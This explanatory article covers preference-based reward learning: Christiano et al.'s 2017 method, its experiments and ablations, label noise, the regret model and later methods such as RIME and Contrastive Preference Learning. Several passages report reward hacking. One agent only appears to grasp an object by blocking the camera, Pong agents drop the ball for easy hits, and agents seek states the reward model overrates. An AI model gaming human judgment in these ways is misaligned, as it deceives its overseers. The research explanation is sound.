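The loss determines how this method handles credit assignment. Consider how the loss for one pair changes when the predicted reward of a single step changes. Under the plain formula,

$$\frac{\partial\, \text{loss}}{\partial\, \hat r_t} = \hat P[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2] - \mu(1)$$

for every step $t$ of clip 1, and the same with the opposite sign for every step of clip 2. Nothing on the right-hand side depends on $t$. In the example, if the person prefers clip 1, the value is $0.731 - 1 = -0.269$, so training pushes the predicted reward of every step in clip 1 up with a strength of 0.269, and that of every step in clip 2 down equally hard. If the person liked three steps out of 25, the other 22 get the same push.

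Only further comparisons can correct this. Imagine clips of just two steps, in which the Hopper can be rotating, standing with its foot forward, or lying on the ground. All predicted rewards start at zero, so the model gives each answer a probability of one half and every push has a strength of 0.5. The person makes two comparisons:

- A clip of rotating and then standing foot forward beats a clip of lying down throughout.
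- A clip of rotating and then lying down beats a clip of standing foot forward and then lying down.

| Push from | Rotating | Foot forward | Lying down |
|---|---|---|---|
| First answer | +0.5 | +0.5 | −1 |
| Second answer | +0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Both | +1 | 0 | −1 |

After the first answer, the foot position wrongly gets as much credit as the rotation. The second answer cancels that credit because the foot position was in the losing clip. With enough comparisons, the steps that matter appear mostly in winning clips and gain reward, while the increases and decreases in reward for irrelevant steps roughly cancel out.

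Real observations rarely repeat exactly, so the method also needs the neural network to treat similar observations alike. Each update changes parameters that affect the predictions for many other observations, so an answer about one rotation can raise the predicted reward of rotations that nobody has watched. This can also spread a mistake. If the foot is forward in every clip with a rotation, answers about those clips can't show whether the person prefers the rotation or the foot position, no matter how many answers there are.

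In *PAWS*, Taranovic, Celik and colleagues (2026) regard this as a basic flaw. The loss depends only on the sum of the rewards over a clip, so many ways of dividing that sum among the steps fit the same answers equally well. But the policy learns from the rewards of individual steps, which may be largely arbitrary. They instead train the policy on the totals of whole clips. *Search-Based Credit Assignment for Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) keeps rewards for single steps but replaces the plain sum with a weighted one that gives more credit to steps resembling an expert's behaviour.

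How serious the ambiguity is depends on how many answers people give. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows that if people make mistakes exactly as the Bradley-Terry model predicts, and answer questions about every possible stretch of behaviour many times, their answers determine the reward of every step that can occur. The mistakes help because their frequency shows how far apart two clips' total rewards are. A person who picks clip 1 in 73% of trials reveals that its total reward is higher by 1, whereas a person who never erred would reveal only which clip is better.

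The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons, but people give only a few thousand answers, so Taranovic and colleagues are right that the division of reward among steps is partly guesswork in practice. The theorem also relies on comparisons between stretches of different lengths, including a single step against no steps. Christiano's program compares only clips of equal length, and Skalse and colleagues leave the effect of restricting length as an open question. Equal-length clips can never reveal a constant added to every step's reward, because the formula compares total rewards and the constant changes both totals equally.

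### Why the reward model learns only differences

Adding 5 to the predicted reward of every step raises both totals in a comparison of 25-step clips by 125. The difference between the totals stays the same, and so does every predicted probability. The answers can therefore show that one step should get more reward than another, but not whether either reward should be positive or negative.

Adding a constant to the reward at every step doesn't change which of two equally long clips has the higher total reward, so comparisons of such clips cannot determine the constant. This does no harm if every run of the agent lasts equally long, since the constant then adds the same amount to every trajectory. But it can ruin the agent's behaviour if the agent affects when a run ends. In a maze where the run ends at the exit, for example, a reward of −1 per step makes the agent hurry out, while a reward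 of +1 per step makes it wander around for as long as it can, even though the two rewards differ only by a constant.

*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* includes a proof that answers based on summed rewards may fail to identify a suitable reward function when trajectories can differ in length. A follow-up, *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023), examines what happens when an agent is trained on learned rewards that contain errors. The damage depended on loops, stretches of behaviour that return the agent to the state it started from. If the rewards in a loop add up to a positive number, the agent can collect reward forever by repeating it.

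Multiplying all the rewards by ten changes the predicted probabilities, so the answers carry some information about scale. It does not change the best policy, however, so the program can rescale the rewards before it trains the policy. This rescaling is necessary because reinforcement learning with neural networks is very sensitive to the size of the rewards. Christiano and colleagues shift the predicted rewards to an average of zero and scale them to a fixed standard deviation, 1 for the robots and 0.05 for the Atari games. The Atari value let them keep the training settings they used with the real game score. Ibarz and colleagues repeated this normalisation every 100,000 steps and also used 0.05, which they had found by trial and error.

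### Removing other clues to the goal

An agent can sometimes learn what to do without any help from the person. In many standard test problems, a run ends when the robot falls over or the player dies. If the predicted rewards happen to be positive on average, the agent receives more total reward by staying alive longer, so it will learn to stay upright even if the reward model has learned nothing from the person's answers.

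The documentation for imitation, a software library that includes the method of Christiano et al., warns that runs of varying length can make tests of reward learning very misleading. In the cartpole task, where a run ends as soon as the pole falls, the learner only has to discover a single bit of information, whether rewards are positive or negative. By default, the library blocks the method on tasks whose runs vary in length.

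Christiano and colleagues removed episode endings triggered by failure from their tests. In the robot tasks, the true reward function instead penalized leaving the permitted range, and the agent had to learn this penalty from the comparisons. The Atari games still restarted after a loss, but the agent received no signal that a life or a game had ended, so it experienced one continuous game.

They also covered the score display in all seven Atari games with a black rectangle. Otherwise the reward model could have learned to read the score, and the experiment would not have tested whether it could learn a goal from game events. For the same reason, they hid the count of enemy ships in BeamRider and the speedometer in the driving game Enduro. In the robot tasks, they dropped the usual penalty for large joint forces because a person watching a clip can't see those forces.

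### Fitting a few thousand answers without memorising them

In the Atari experiments, the program trained the reward model on roughly one label for every ten steps the agent took. Over a run of tens of millions of steps, it reused each of the about 5,500 labels hundreds of times on average. A neural network trained this way can memorise the labels and then make poor predictions for new clips.

To guard against this, the program trains three reward models, each on its own random sample of the labels. The samples are drawn with replacement, so some labels appear more than once and others not at all. The program normalises each model's predictions before averaging them, because otherwise the models' arbitrary constants and scales would affect the average. Averaging reduces errors that only one of the models makes. To choose queries, the program draws ten times as many candidate pairs as it needs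 and shows the person those on which the models disagree most.

For each model, the program also sets aside a fraction $1/e$ of the labels, about 37%, and uses them only to test the predictions. A random sample of this kind leaves out the same share on average. If the loss on the held-out labels is much higher than the loss on the training labels, the model is memorising the training labels. To limit this, the program uses regularisation, which penalises large parameters, and adjusts the penalty to keep the held-out loss between 1.1 and 1.5 times the training loss. For Atari, it also switches off randomly chosen parts of the network during training. Ibarz and colleagues later added random noise to the images.

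### When the person answers

The policy changes throughout training, so the timing of the answers matters as well as their number. Training needs early answers because an untrained reward model could lead the policy to learn bad behavior that later training never corrects. The program therefore starts by showing the person clips from an untrained policy, which moves at random. In the Atari games, it then trains the reward model on the person's answers before the policy starts to learn. But if the person gave all their answers at this point, they would never judge situations that only a better policy reaches, such as the later part of a backflip.

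The compromise is a rate of questions that falls as training goes on. After $T$ frames of experience, the rate is proportional to

$$\frac{c}{T + c},$$

where $c$ is 2 million for the robots and 5 million for Atari. With $c$ at 5 million, the rate falls to half its starting value after 5 million frames and to a tenth after 45 million. Real contractors followed this schedule only loosely, because they worked at uneven speeds.

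| Setting | Simulated robots | Atari games |
|---|---|---|
| Length of a clip | 1.5 seconds (15 to 60 steps) | 1.7 seconds (25 steps) |
| Input to the reward model | observation and action | last four screen images |
| Answers about the untrained policy | a quarter of the total | 500 |
| Frames until the rate of questions halves | 2 million | 5 million |

As labels accumulate, the old ones begin to outnumber the new ones, which concern the agent's current behaviour. For Atari, the program therefore trains the reward model only on the latest 3,000 labels. By the end of a run with 5,500 labels, it has dropped the oldest 2,500, including all those about the untrained policy. This keeps the reward model accurate for current behaviour, but its predictions may get worse for early mistakes that the agent has stopped making.

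## What the 2017 experiments found

Christiano and colleagues tested their method mainly on tasks that already had a reward function, so that they could measure success. They hid the reward from the agent, trained the agent on comparisons alone, and then used the hidden reward to score its behaviour. They wanted it to score nearly as well as an agent trained on the same reward with ordinary reinforcement learning.

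### The tests and how few runs they had

The tests covered eight simulated robot tasks and seven Atari games. Five of the robots had to move (Hopper, Walker, Swimmer, Cheetah and Ant), one was an arm that had to reach a target, and two had to balance pendulums, one single and one double. The games were BeamRider, Breakout, Enduro, Pong, Qbert, Seaquest and Space Invaders.

Contractors who didn't know the algorithm compared clips after reading a short description of the task. They played each game for five minutes before labelling it. In separate runs, a script compared the clips instead, always choosing the one with the higher total hidden reward and calling a tie if the totals were equal.

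The contractors had specific instructions. For the Hopper, the better clip was whichever showed the body moving further to the right, with height as the tiebreaker. These instructions are close to a reward function written in words. The benchmark results therefore show that people can use comparisons to teach an agent a known goal, which is easier than teaching it a goal that nobody can spell out.

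The evidence from human labels is also limited. The results for the scripted teacher and for ordinary reinforcement learning average five runs per robot task and three per game, but each task had only one run with human labels. One of the researchers labelled the Reacher (the arm) and the Cheetah because time was short. On the Hopper, one contractor strayed from the labelling schedule, and the agent's progress was irregular.

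A single training run can be misleading. In *Lessons Learned Reproducing a Deep Reinforcement Learning Paper*, Matthew Rahtz describes rebuilding the method as a side project. Settings that had worked on a toy task, moving a dot to the centre of a square, succeeded in only one of three repeat runs. Rahtz did get a Pong agent to beat the computer every time, which is some independent confirmation of the method. But because runs can vary this much, small differences between the 2017 results from human and scripted feedback mean very little.

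### Simulated robots

With 700 labels, the agents nearly matched the average performance of ordinary reinforcement learning on all eight robot tasks, but their training was less stable and varied more. Depending on the task, it would take between the same number of human answers and about twice as many to match the scripted ones, except on the Ant task, where human answers worked better.

With 1,400 scripted labels, the agents did slightly better than with the true reward. This is odd, since the scripted teacher's answers contain no information beyond that reward. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the learned reward is better shaped, because it is positive for any behaviour that usually comes before a high reward. That would fit the way the reward model assigns credit to every step of a preferred clip, since the agent would then be rewarded for steps leading up to a success earlier than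 under the true reward. The advantage was small, though, and some of it may be chance.

These tasks were also easy in one respect, because the true rewards were at most quadratic functions of the observations and a much simpler model than a neural network could have learned them.

*Weak Human Preference Supervision For Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) repeated the 2017 method on five simulated robots with 700 and 1,400 human labels. More labels generally led to higher rewards. On the Walker, the method with 1,400 labels finished roughly 500 points above ordinary reinforcement learning. This supports the original result, although the baseline used a different reinforcement learning algorithm.

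### Atari games

The method worked less well on the games. The table's middle column compares agents trained on scripted labels with agents trained on the true score. The last two columns give approximate scores with scripted labels, which Ibarz and colleagues compiled when they repeated the tests with a different reinforcement learning algorithm. They did not test Space Invaders.

| Game | Scripted labels against the true score (2017) | 5,500 labels (2017) | 6,800 labels (2018) |
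|---|---|---|---|
| BeamRider | equal or close, even with 3,300 labels | 10,000 | 3,000 |
| Pong | equal or close, even with 3,300 labels | 20 | 19 |
| Seaquest | close in the end, but slower | 1,200 | 1,000 |
| Qbert | close in the end, but slower | 13,000 | 5,800 |
| Breakout | never equal, but much improved | 20 | 100 |
| Space Invaders | never equal, but often passed the first level | – | – |
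| Enduro | hard to learn either way | 0 | 1,600 |

In most games, 5,500 human labels worked about as well as the same number of scripted labels, or slightly worse. They were often comparable to 3,300 scripted labels, which would make a human label worth about 60% of a scripted one.

Qbert and Enduro did not follow this pattern. In Qbert, a character hops around a pyramid and changes the colour of its blocks. The agent trained on human labels never learned to finish the first level. Scripted labels worked, so the problem was probably in the human labels. Christiano and colleagues suspect that short clips of Qbert are confusing to judge. In Enduro, human labels worked far better than scripted ones.

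The researchers' own accounts differ on Breakout. Leike and colleagues write that the system "failed to work at all" in Qbert and Breakout, whereas the 2017 paper describes substantial improvement in Breakout. The score of 20 fits either description, because it is clearly better than an untrained agent's but far below the 310 that an agent in the 2018 study reached with the true score and human demonstrations. In Seaquest, the 2017 agent matched the baseline but did not play well. The 2018 agent, again with the true score and demonstrations, reached 12,400, about ten times the 2017 result.

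The last two columns of the table show how much the results depend on the reinforcement learning algorithm. The 2017 team used a policy gradient method for the games, while Ibarz and colleagues used DQN, which estimates how much reward each action will lead to. With DQN, the Enduro score rose from 0 to 1,600, but the BeamRider score fell from 10,000 to 3,000. The 2018 study also used more labels and a single reward model, so the algorithm may not explain all of the difference. Still, the Enduro result suggests that an agent can fail even when the labels are good, if it doesn't find the behaviour that earns the reward.

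### When human answers beat the official reward

In Enduro, the agent scores by overtaking other cars, which it rarely does while still driving more or less at random. Neither the score nor labels based on it therefore give the agent much to learn from. The contractors tended to favour any progress towards overtaking, so the agent could earn reward for getting closer to the car in front. With their labels, it did better than the same algorithm trained on the true score.

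The Ant result has a similar explanation. Contractors had to choose the clip in which the robot was standing upright, or else the one in which its body was higher, and they used speed only to break ties. The official reward also included a bonus for staying upright, but that bonus was less useful. The result is partly due to the instructions, since the contractors were applying the researchers' ranking of aims.

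Human comparisons can also introduce the same shaping errors as a hand-written reward function. When Ibarz and colleagues compared human with scripted labels, using agents that had also learned from demonstrations, human labels were better only in BeamRider. They were clearly worse in Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge, where the player explores a maze of rooms. In Pong and Breakout, the person cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the agent could sometimes do better by dropping the ball to get an easy hit after the restart. In Montezuma's Revenge, the person penalised deaths, which don't lower the score, and the agent became passive.

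### Behaviours without a reward function

The three new behaviours come closest to the method's intended use. The researchers gave all the answers themselves.

- The Hopper's backflip took about 900 queries. The robot landed upright and repeated the movement consistently.
- The Half-Cheetah, a two-legged running robot, learned to move forward on one leg from 800 queries, in less than an hour.
- In Enduro, the agent learned to keep level with other cars from about 1,300 queries and 4 million frames of play.

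The Enduro agent stayed almost exactly level with moving cars for a substantial part of each run. But changes in the background disrupted its driving, apparently because it hadn't learned from the labels to ignore them.

These behaviours had no true reward to check against, so the evidence for them is videos and the researchers' own judgment. That is reasonable for a backflip, which is easy to recognise, but judging by eye is not always reliable, and OpenAI mentions a robot hand that only appeared to grasp an object. The three behaviours do show that researchers who know what they want can get it with about a thousand comparisons and no reward formula, but they don't show how well contractors would have done.

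### What happened when parts of the method were changed

Christiano's team also ran six ablations, experiments that remove or change one part of a system to see what it contributes. All of them used the scripted teacher, with 700 labels for the robot tasks and about 5,500 for the games. Since this teacher never makes mistakes, wrong labels can't explain any of the failures.

| Change | Effect |
|---|---|
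| All labels collected at the start | poor performance and sometimes bizarre behaviour |
| Single time steps instead of clips (robots only) | much worse for the same number of labels |
| Exact total rewards instead of comparisons | much worse on the robots, mixed in the games |
| Random pairs instead of pairs on which the reward models disagree | better in some tasks |
| One reward model instead of three, with random pairs | shown only as curves, without discussion |
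| No penalty on large parameters | shown only as curves, without discussion |

In one test, the scripted teacher gave the true total reward of each clip instead of saying which of two clips was better, and the reward model learned to predict that total. On the robot tasks, this worked much worse than comparisons, even though totals are much more informative. Christiano and colleagues think the totals were hard to predict because the size of the rewards varied a lot. In the games, they had removed most of this variation by reducing rewards almost to their sign, and neither kind of label was consistently better. Comparisons may therefore work better than scores even when the scorer is perfectly consistent, which real people are not.

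The result with random pairs shows that the program could succeed without its method of choosing questions. Ibarz and colleagues also found no benefit from choosing pairs by disagreement, and trained agents successfully with only one reward model.

### Why the questions have to continue during training

In one ablation, the scripted teacher gave all its answers at the start, about clips from an untrained policy. In Pong, the agent then sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, and played extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of shots.

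An untrained Pong player moves its paddle at random, so it often misses the ball and seldom scores. A reward model trained on clips of its play would learn that missing is bad but very little about getting the ball past the opponent. An agent trained on that reward could maximize it by rallying endlessly. A few later comparisons between a rally and a winning shot could have taught the reward model to value scoring, but the teacher had stopped comparing clips by then.

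Leike and colleagues also warn that as the agent explores, the reward model will predict too high a reward for some situations that no label covers. Because the agent is trained to maximise the predicted reward, it will seek out those situations. If the teacher keeps answering questions, they will see clips of this behaviour, and their answers can lower the predicted reward.

Ibarz and colleagues tested whether a finished reward model could train a new agent without further labels. They froze the reward models from successful runs in nine games and trained new agents on them from scratch. If a model had captured the goal of the game, the new agent should have learned more easily than the original did. The new agents did not do significantly better in any game, and they did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. The predicted reward rose dramatically while the real score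 collapsed. Such drops sometimes happened during ordinary training with continuing labels too, but those agents recovered.

McKinney, Krueger and colleagues found the same weakness on the simulated Cheetah in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (2023). They kept the number of scripted labels fixed but varied how long the agent trained between rounds of questions, so total training ranged from 1 million to 8 million steps. With more training, the original agent performed better, but new agents trained on its finished reward model performed worse. In the longest runs, most of the labelled clips showed good running. McKinney and colleagues think these clips gave the reward model too little information about bad movement and how to improve it, which a new agent needs first.

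They also found that the number of reward models can matter in a way the 2017 ablations could not detect, because those ablations scored only original agents. In a small gridworld, the original agent performed about equally well with a single reward model or the average of five. New agents trained on a single reward model sometimes failed almost completely, while new agents trained on the average of five did at least as well as the original agent.

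The reward model is unreliable for a skilled agent if its labels come from the start of training, and for a beginner if they come mostly from skilled behaviour. The high scores in 2017 therefore show that the method can produce a good policy, but not that its reward model describes the task well enough to be reused. This matters if someone later wants to train a different agent on the same reward, but not if they only want the policy.

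Learned rewards don't always fail in this way. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) tested reward functions corrected with feedback in simulations of traffic control, glucose monitoring and a pandemic. New policies trained on them were nearly optimal in all three. But in glucose monitoring, performance got worse when training ran much longer than it had during the correction process.

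### Single frames against clips

On the robot tasks, the same number of labels was much less useful when they compared single steps instead of clips. These labels came from a scripted teacher, which doesn't need the context that people might need to judge a single frame, so the clips must have an advantage unrelated to human understanding. Comparing two 25-step clips gives the reward model information about 50 steps, rather than the two it gets from comparing single steps.

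Comparing two 25-step clips shows only which clip has the higher total reward, while 25 comparisons of single steps would show the better step in each of 25 pairs. This is consistent with Christiano and colleagues' finding that longer clips were much more helpful per clip but much less helpful per frame.

People needed a while to understand the situation in very short clips, so making these clips slightly longer added almost no time. With longer clips, the time grew roughly in proportion to the length, so doubling the length roughly doubled the time without doubling the information. The team therefore tried to use the shortest clips for which time was already proportional to length, and ended up with clips of one to two seconds.

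Later experiments with scripted teachers support both halves of this finding. *LEMUR* (2026) includes a test on a version of the Cheetah with two teachers that have different preferences, each answering 300 queries. Agents trained on single steps or 35-step clips learned faster at first but soon stopped improving, and agents trained on 50-step clips overtook them. Clip length also mattered more than the choice of pairs. However, the longer clips showed the teachers more behaviour in total, so this test confirms only the advantage per clip.

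Assmus, Zhang and Ying (2026), in *SP3O*, instead kept the total number of time steps shown to the teacher fixed. Their method trains the policy without a reward model, and assumes that a person judges a clip partly by what they expect to happen after it ends. They proved that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the error in estimating how good a policy is from the clips is at most

$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{L\ln(2/\delta)}{N}} + \gamma^{L-1}\nu,$$

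where $L$ is the length of a clip, $N$ the total number of steps shown, and $\nu$ the largest possible error in the person's guess about the future. The discount factor $\gamma$, a number below 1, makes later rewards count for less.

Longer clips increase the first term, because the same number of steps makes fewer clips, but reduce the second, because the guess is about a more distant future. With $\gamma = 0.95$, for example, the second term is 81% of $\nu$ for 5-step clips and 14% for 40-step clips. A larger $N$ shrinks the first term, so the best clip length should increase with the amount of behaviour the teacher can watch.

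Assmus and colleagues found this pattern on the Half-Cheetah when they tried clip lengths from 5 to 40 steps with six viewing budgets. The best lengths in their experiment may not carry over to the 2017 method, whose contractors had instructions to judge only what they saw in the clip. But the result suggests that no single clip length is best for every budget.

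## Human error, other models of choice, and training without a reward model

Christiano and colleagues assume that people choose the clip with the higher total reward, apart from occasional mistakes. If people choose in some other way, the reward model will learn the wrong rewards, and collecting more answers may not correct them.

### How people's answers differ from summed reward

In *Residual Reward Models*, Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues (2025) asked five volunteers to compare clips of a simulated robot arm opening a window. The screen showed each clip's total official reward as a guide for doubtful cases. In comparisons like their published example, most volunteers still preferred the clip with the lower total, because a clip that scores well can look clumsy or indirect to a person. Cao and colleagues don't report how often this happened.

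This observation doesn't refute the assumption of summed reward, because the assumption concerns the person's own reward function, which nobody can observe. A person who dislikes clumsy movements may be adding up rewards that penalise clumsiness. Similarly, a script that rewarded hits could have given answers like the Pong labels that favoured hitting the ball over scoring. These cases show only that the official reward is a poor substitute for what a person wants.

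The assumption that people prefer the clip with the higher total reward is harder to defend when the clips start in different situations. In 2022, Knox and colleagues gave the example of two clips of a car near a brick wall. In one, the car speeds towards the wall and the clip ends just before an unavoidable crash. In the other, the car starts out heading for the wall but escapes with a scrape. The first clip has the higher total reward because nothing bad has happened yet, but most people would probably prefer the second. A reward model could fit that preference by giving a low reward to driving fast towards walls. That low reward would be a forecast of later rewards, and an algorithm that treats it as a reward will count the same crash more than once.

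People can also misjudge what they see. In its 2017 announcement, OpenAI described a robot that was supposed to grasp an object but instead placed its hand between the object and the camera, so it only appeared to grasp the object. OpenAI added thick white lines to the scene to help people judge depth. Collecting more comparisons would not have solved the problem, because anyone watching from that camera was likely to make the same mistake. Training also makes such mistakes more common than they would be by chance, because it reinforces any behaviour people approve of, including behaviour that only looks right.

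### The regret model

Knox and colleagues proposed that people judge how good the agent's decisions were, and not how much reward it collected. Let $V^*(s)$ be the total reward that an agent can expect from state $s$ onwards if it always chooses the best action. Let $Q^*(s,a)$ be the total it can expect if it first takes action $a$ and then always chooses the best action. The regret of a step is the difference, $V^*(s) - Q^*(s,a)$, which is zero for the best action and positive for any other. The regret of a clip is the sum over its steps, and the model predicts that

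$$P[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2] = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\text{regret}(\sigma^2) - \text{regret}(\sigma^1))}}.$$

This is the Bradley-Terry formula with regret in place of total reward, and with the sign reversed because less regret is better.

If chance plays no part in what happens, most of the terms in the sum cancel and leave

$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = V^*(s_{\text{start}}) - \big(R(\sigma) + V^*(s_{\text{end}})\big),$$

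where $R(\sigma)$ is the total reward in the clip. Suppose that in the car example a crash costs 5, a scrape costs 2, and nothing else earns or costs anything.

| Clip | Total reward | Best possible from the start | Best possible from the end | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car speeds towards the wall | 0 | 0 | −5 | 5 |
| Car escapes with a scrape | −2 | −2 | 0 | 0 |

The chance that a person prefers the escaping car is 12% if people choose by summed reward, but more than 99% if they choose by regret, because that driver did as well as possible from such a bad position.

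The two models agree if both clips start in the same state and continue to the end of the task, again provided that chance plays no part, because the clips then have equally good starting points and nothing after them is left to judge. The choice of model therefore matters less for Akrour's whole trajectories, which all started from the same situation, than for short clips from the middle of a run.

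When outcomes depend partly on chance, regret reflects the quality of a decision rather than luck. Suppose an agent can play safe for a reward of 0, or gamble with equal chances of winning 11 and losing 10. The gamble is worth taking because it earns 0.5 on average, but it would not be if the prize were 9. A person who chose by summed reward and never made a mistake would prefer winning to playing safe, and playing safe to losing, in both cases, so the agent could not learn from their answers whether to gamble. A person who chose by regret would prefer the gamble when the prize is 11, even if it lost, and would prefer playing safe when the prize is 9, even if the gamble won.

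Knox and colleagues proved that with unlimited comparisons, answers based on regret always determine the best policies, whether or not people make mistakes. Answers based on summed reward can fail to determine them if people make no mistakes. Using regret also removes the problem of the unknown constant in tasks where runs can differ in length, because a constant that changes the best behaviour also changes which clips have less regret.

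### Do people judge by regret?

These proofs show that regret-based answers would be more useful, but not that people give them. To find out how people do choose, Knox and colleagues recruited participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk and taught them a game in which a delivery van crosses a 10-by-10 grid. Reaching the destination earned 50 dollars, hitting a sheep cost 50, and most moves cost a dollar or two. The participants played the game before they compared any clips, so the experimenters had good reason to think they knew the reward function participants had in mind. This makes the study a much better test than the window task. After the experimenters removed people who had misunderstood the game, 1,812 answers from 50 people remained.

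The regret model predicted these answers with an average loss of 0.57, compared with 0.62 for summed reward and 0.69 for guessing. This means the regret model gave the person's actual answer a probability of roughly 57%, while summed reward gave it roughly 54%. Regret is the better model, but neither predicts individual answers well. In a second analysis, limited to pairs with the same difference in total reward, people still tended to prefer the clip in which the van's prospects had improved more between start and end, which summed reward can't explain.

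The choice of model affected the resulting policies mostly when there were few answers. With roughly 20 to 90 answers, the regret model led to near-optimal driving more often than the summed-reward model did, and with about 180 or more, both always did. But the experimenters had collected some of the comparisons to help the summed-reward model. Without those comparisons, it had performed worse than random driving. Runs of the delivery game vary in length, so the unknown constant may account for part of that failure.

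People may not choose the same way in every study. Knox and colleagues think that people can judge either decisions or outcomes, and that training or the interface can influence which they judge. The contractors in 2017, who were told to ignore everything outside the clip, may have come closer to summing rewards than the delivery players did.

Assmus and colleagues object that people often don't know the best possible behaviour, so they can't tell how far an action falls short of it. This is a reasonable worry for a task like a backflip. It also applies to the delivery game, which the experimenters designed so that the best move was hard to find from most positions, but regret still predicted people's answers better there.

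Assmus and colleagues propose instead that people add the reward in the clip to the reward they expect the current policy to earn afterwards. To do this, people need only extrapolate from the behaviour they are watching. In the car example, the doomed car would score −5 and the escaping car −2 if it then drove on safely, so this model also predicts that people prefer the escape. But it does not adjust for a bad start. If the reward for the scrape had been −6, the model would predict a preference for the doomed car, even though the other driver had made no mistake. Assmus and colleagues did not test their model on people's answers.

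### How much damage wrong answers do

Whichever model of choice is right, people also press the wrong key or lose concentration. *B-Pref*, a 2021 benchmark by Kimin Lee and others, uses scripted teachers, each with a particular weakness, to simulate imperfect people.

| Teacher | How it answers |
|---|---|
| Oracle | always picks the clip with the higher total reward |
| Equal | calls a tie if the totals are close |
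| Skip | gives no answer if both totals are low |
| Myopic | gives more weight to the later steps of a clip |
| Stochastic | follows the Bradley-Terry formula, so it errs mostly on close pairs |
| Mistake | gives the wrong answer with a fixed probability, however easy the pair |

In *RIME*, Cheng, Xiong and colleagues (2024) tested PEBBLE, a widely used successor to the 2017 method, with several of these teachers. In a task where a robot arm presses a button, PEBBLE succeeded almost every time with the Oracle, Equal, Skip and Myopic teachers. With the Mistake teacher and 10,000 labels, it succeeded in 93% of attempts when one answer in ten was wrong, but in only 22% when one in five was.

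Methods vary a lot in how many wrong answers they can tolerate. In the experiments of Cao and colleagues, another algorithm succeeded in only 16% of attempts at the same task with 10% wrong answers, and in 2% with 15%. Their own method starts with a rough reward function and uses the answers only to correct it. When that function was hand-written, the method succeeded in 99% of attempts with 10% wrong answers and 46% with 15%. Cao and colleagues explain that the Mistake teacher is so harmful because it gets easy pairs wrong as often as hard ones, and no reward function can account for such labels.

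The 2017 method allows for 10% of answers being random, which amounts to 5% being wrong, since half of random answers are right by chance. But this error rate is a fixed guess, and the method has no step for identifying which labels are wrong.

### Filtering suspect labels

RIME tries to find incorrect labels. Neural networks tend to learn general patterns before they memorise exceptions, so a label that contradicts the general pattern has a high loss early in training, and RIME can treat it as suspect.

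To set a threshold, Cheng and colleagues suppose that the loss on every correct label is at most $\rho$. The model then gives every correct answer a probability of at least $e^{-\rho}$, which leaves at most $1 - e^{-\rho}$ for the wrong answer. The loss on a wrong label must therefore be at least

$$-\ln(1 - e^{-\rho}) \approx -\ln\rho + \frac{\rho}{2}.$$

If $\rho$ is 0.3, for example, every wrong label has a loss of at least 1.35. The program keeps labels whose loss is below the threshold and leaves out those above it, except that it reverses a label if the model gives the person's answer a probability of less than 1 in 1,000. It raises the threshold when losses vary widely, particularly early in training, because a correct label about unfamiliar behaviour can also have a high loss.

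Correct labels are guaranteed to be separable from wrong ones only if $\rho$ is below $\ln 2$, or about 0.69, which means that the reward model must already favour the right answer in every correctly labelled pair. Its starting point is therefore very important. RIME first lets the agent explore without any human answers, giving it a bonus for reaching unfamiliar states, and trains the reward model to predict that bonus. The reward model is then already partly trained when the answers arrive, and the policy keeps what it learned while exploring.

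With 30% wrong answers, RIME succeeded in 80% of attempts at pressing the button and 59% at hammering a nail-like screw into a wall, compared with 22% and 9% for PEBBLE. Despite its filtering, RIME still did worse as wrong answers became more common. On a simulated walking robot with 500 labels, its average score fell from 909 to 493 when the error rate rose from 10% to 30%, and doubling the number of labels raised it only to 741. It failed on that robot with 45% wrong answers and on the Cheetah with 40%, even with ten times as many labels as usual.

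Filtering may also discard or even reverse the answers that could correct the reward model, and these tests can't reveal that problem. When the model is wrong about what the person wants, it assigns those answers the lowest probability. Filtering can't catch mistakes that everyone makes either, such as the one about the grasping robot, because those labels are consistent with one another.

### Five students teach a backflip

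Cheng and colleagues also tested RIME with five students who had no background in robotics. They told the students only that the Hopper should learn backflips. Each agent learned from 100 answers by a single student. The program mixed clips from RIME and PEBBLE so that the students couldn't tell which algorithm they were teaching. Answering took each student about five minutes, or twenty including the wait for new clips. The Hopper learned to do several backflips in a row with RIME, which clearly outperformed PEBBLE.

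Nearly 40% of the students' answers disagreed with the backflip formula that OpenAI's team wrote in 2017. Cheng and colleagues treat this as the students' error rate, but in their own simulations RIME broke down at similar error rates, even with up to 10,000 labels. The difference in tasks might explain this, but more likely, many of the disagreements weren't random mistakes. The formula has no term for landing upright, so a student who cared about the landing would often disagree with it for a good reason. Other disagreements may have been over close calls, where a wrong answer does little harm. The experiment therefore shows that RIME can learn from untrained people, but not that it can learn when 40% of their answers are wrong.

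### Contrastive Preference Learning

If people judge by regret, a program can skip the reward model altogether. Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Preference Learning*, start from the advantage of an action, $A^*(s,a) = Q^*(s,a) - V^*(s)$, which is simply its regret with a minus sign. They then use a version of reinforcement learning that rewards the agent for varied actions as well as for doing the task. In that version, the best policy $\pi^*$ and the advantage determine each other:

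$$A^*(s,a) = \alpha \ln \pi^*(a \mid s),$$

where $\pi^*(a \mid s)$ is the probability of choosing action $a$ in state $s$, and $\alpha$ sets how much variety is worth. An action's advantage therefore tells the program how often the best policy should choose it.

Putting this into the regret model gives a formula for the person's answer that contains only the policy. The score of a clip becomes

$$S(\sigma) = \sum_t \gamma^t \alpha \ln \pi(a_t \mid s_t),$$

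where $\gamma$ is the discount factor, and the chance that the person prefers clip 1 is a logistic function of $S(\sigma^1) - S(\sigma^2)$. Training adjusts the policy until it predicts the answers well. This is ordinary supervised learning, with no rewards and no trial and error.

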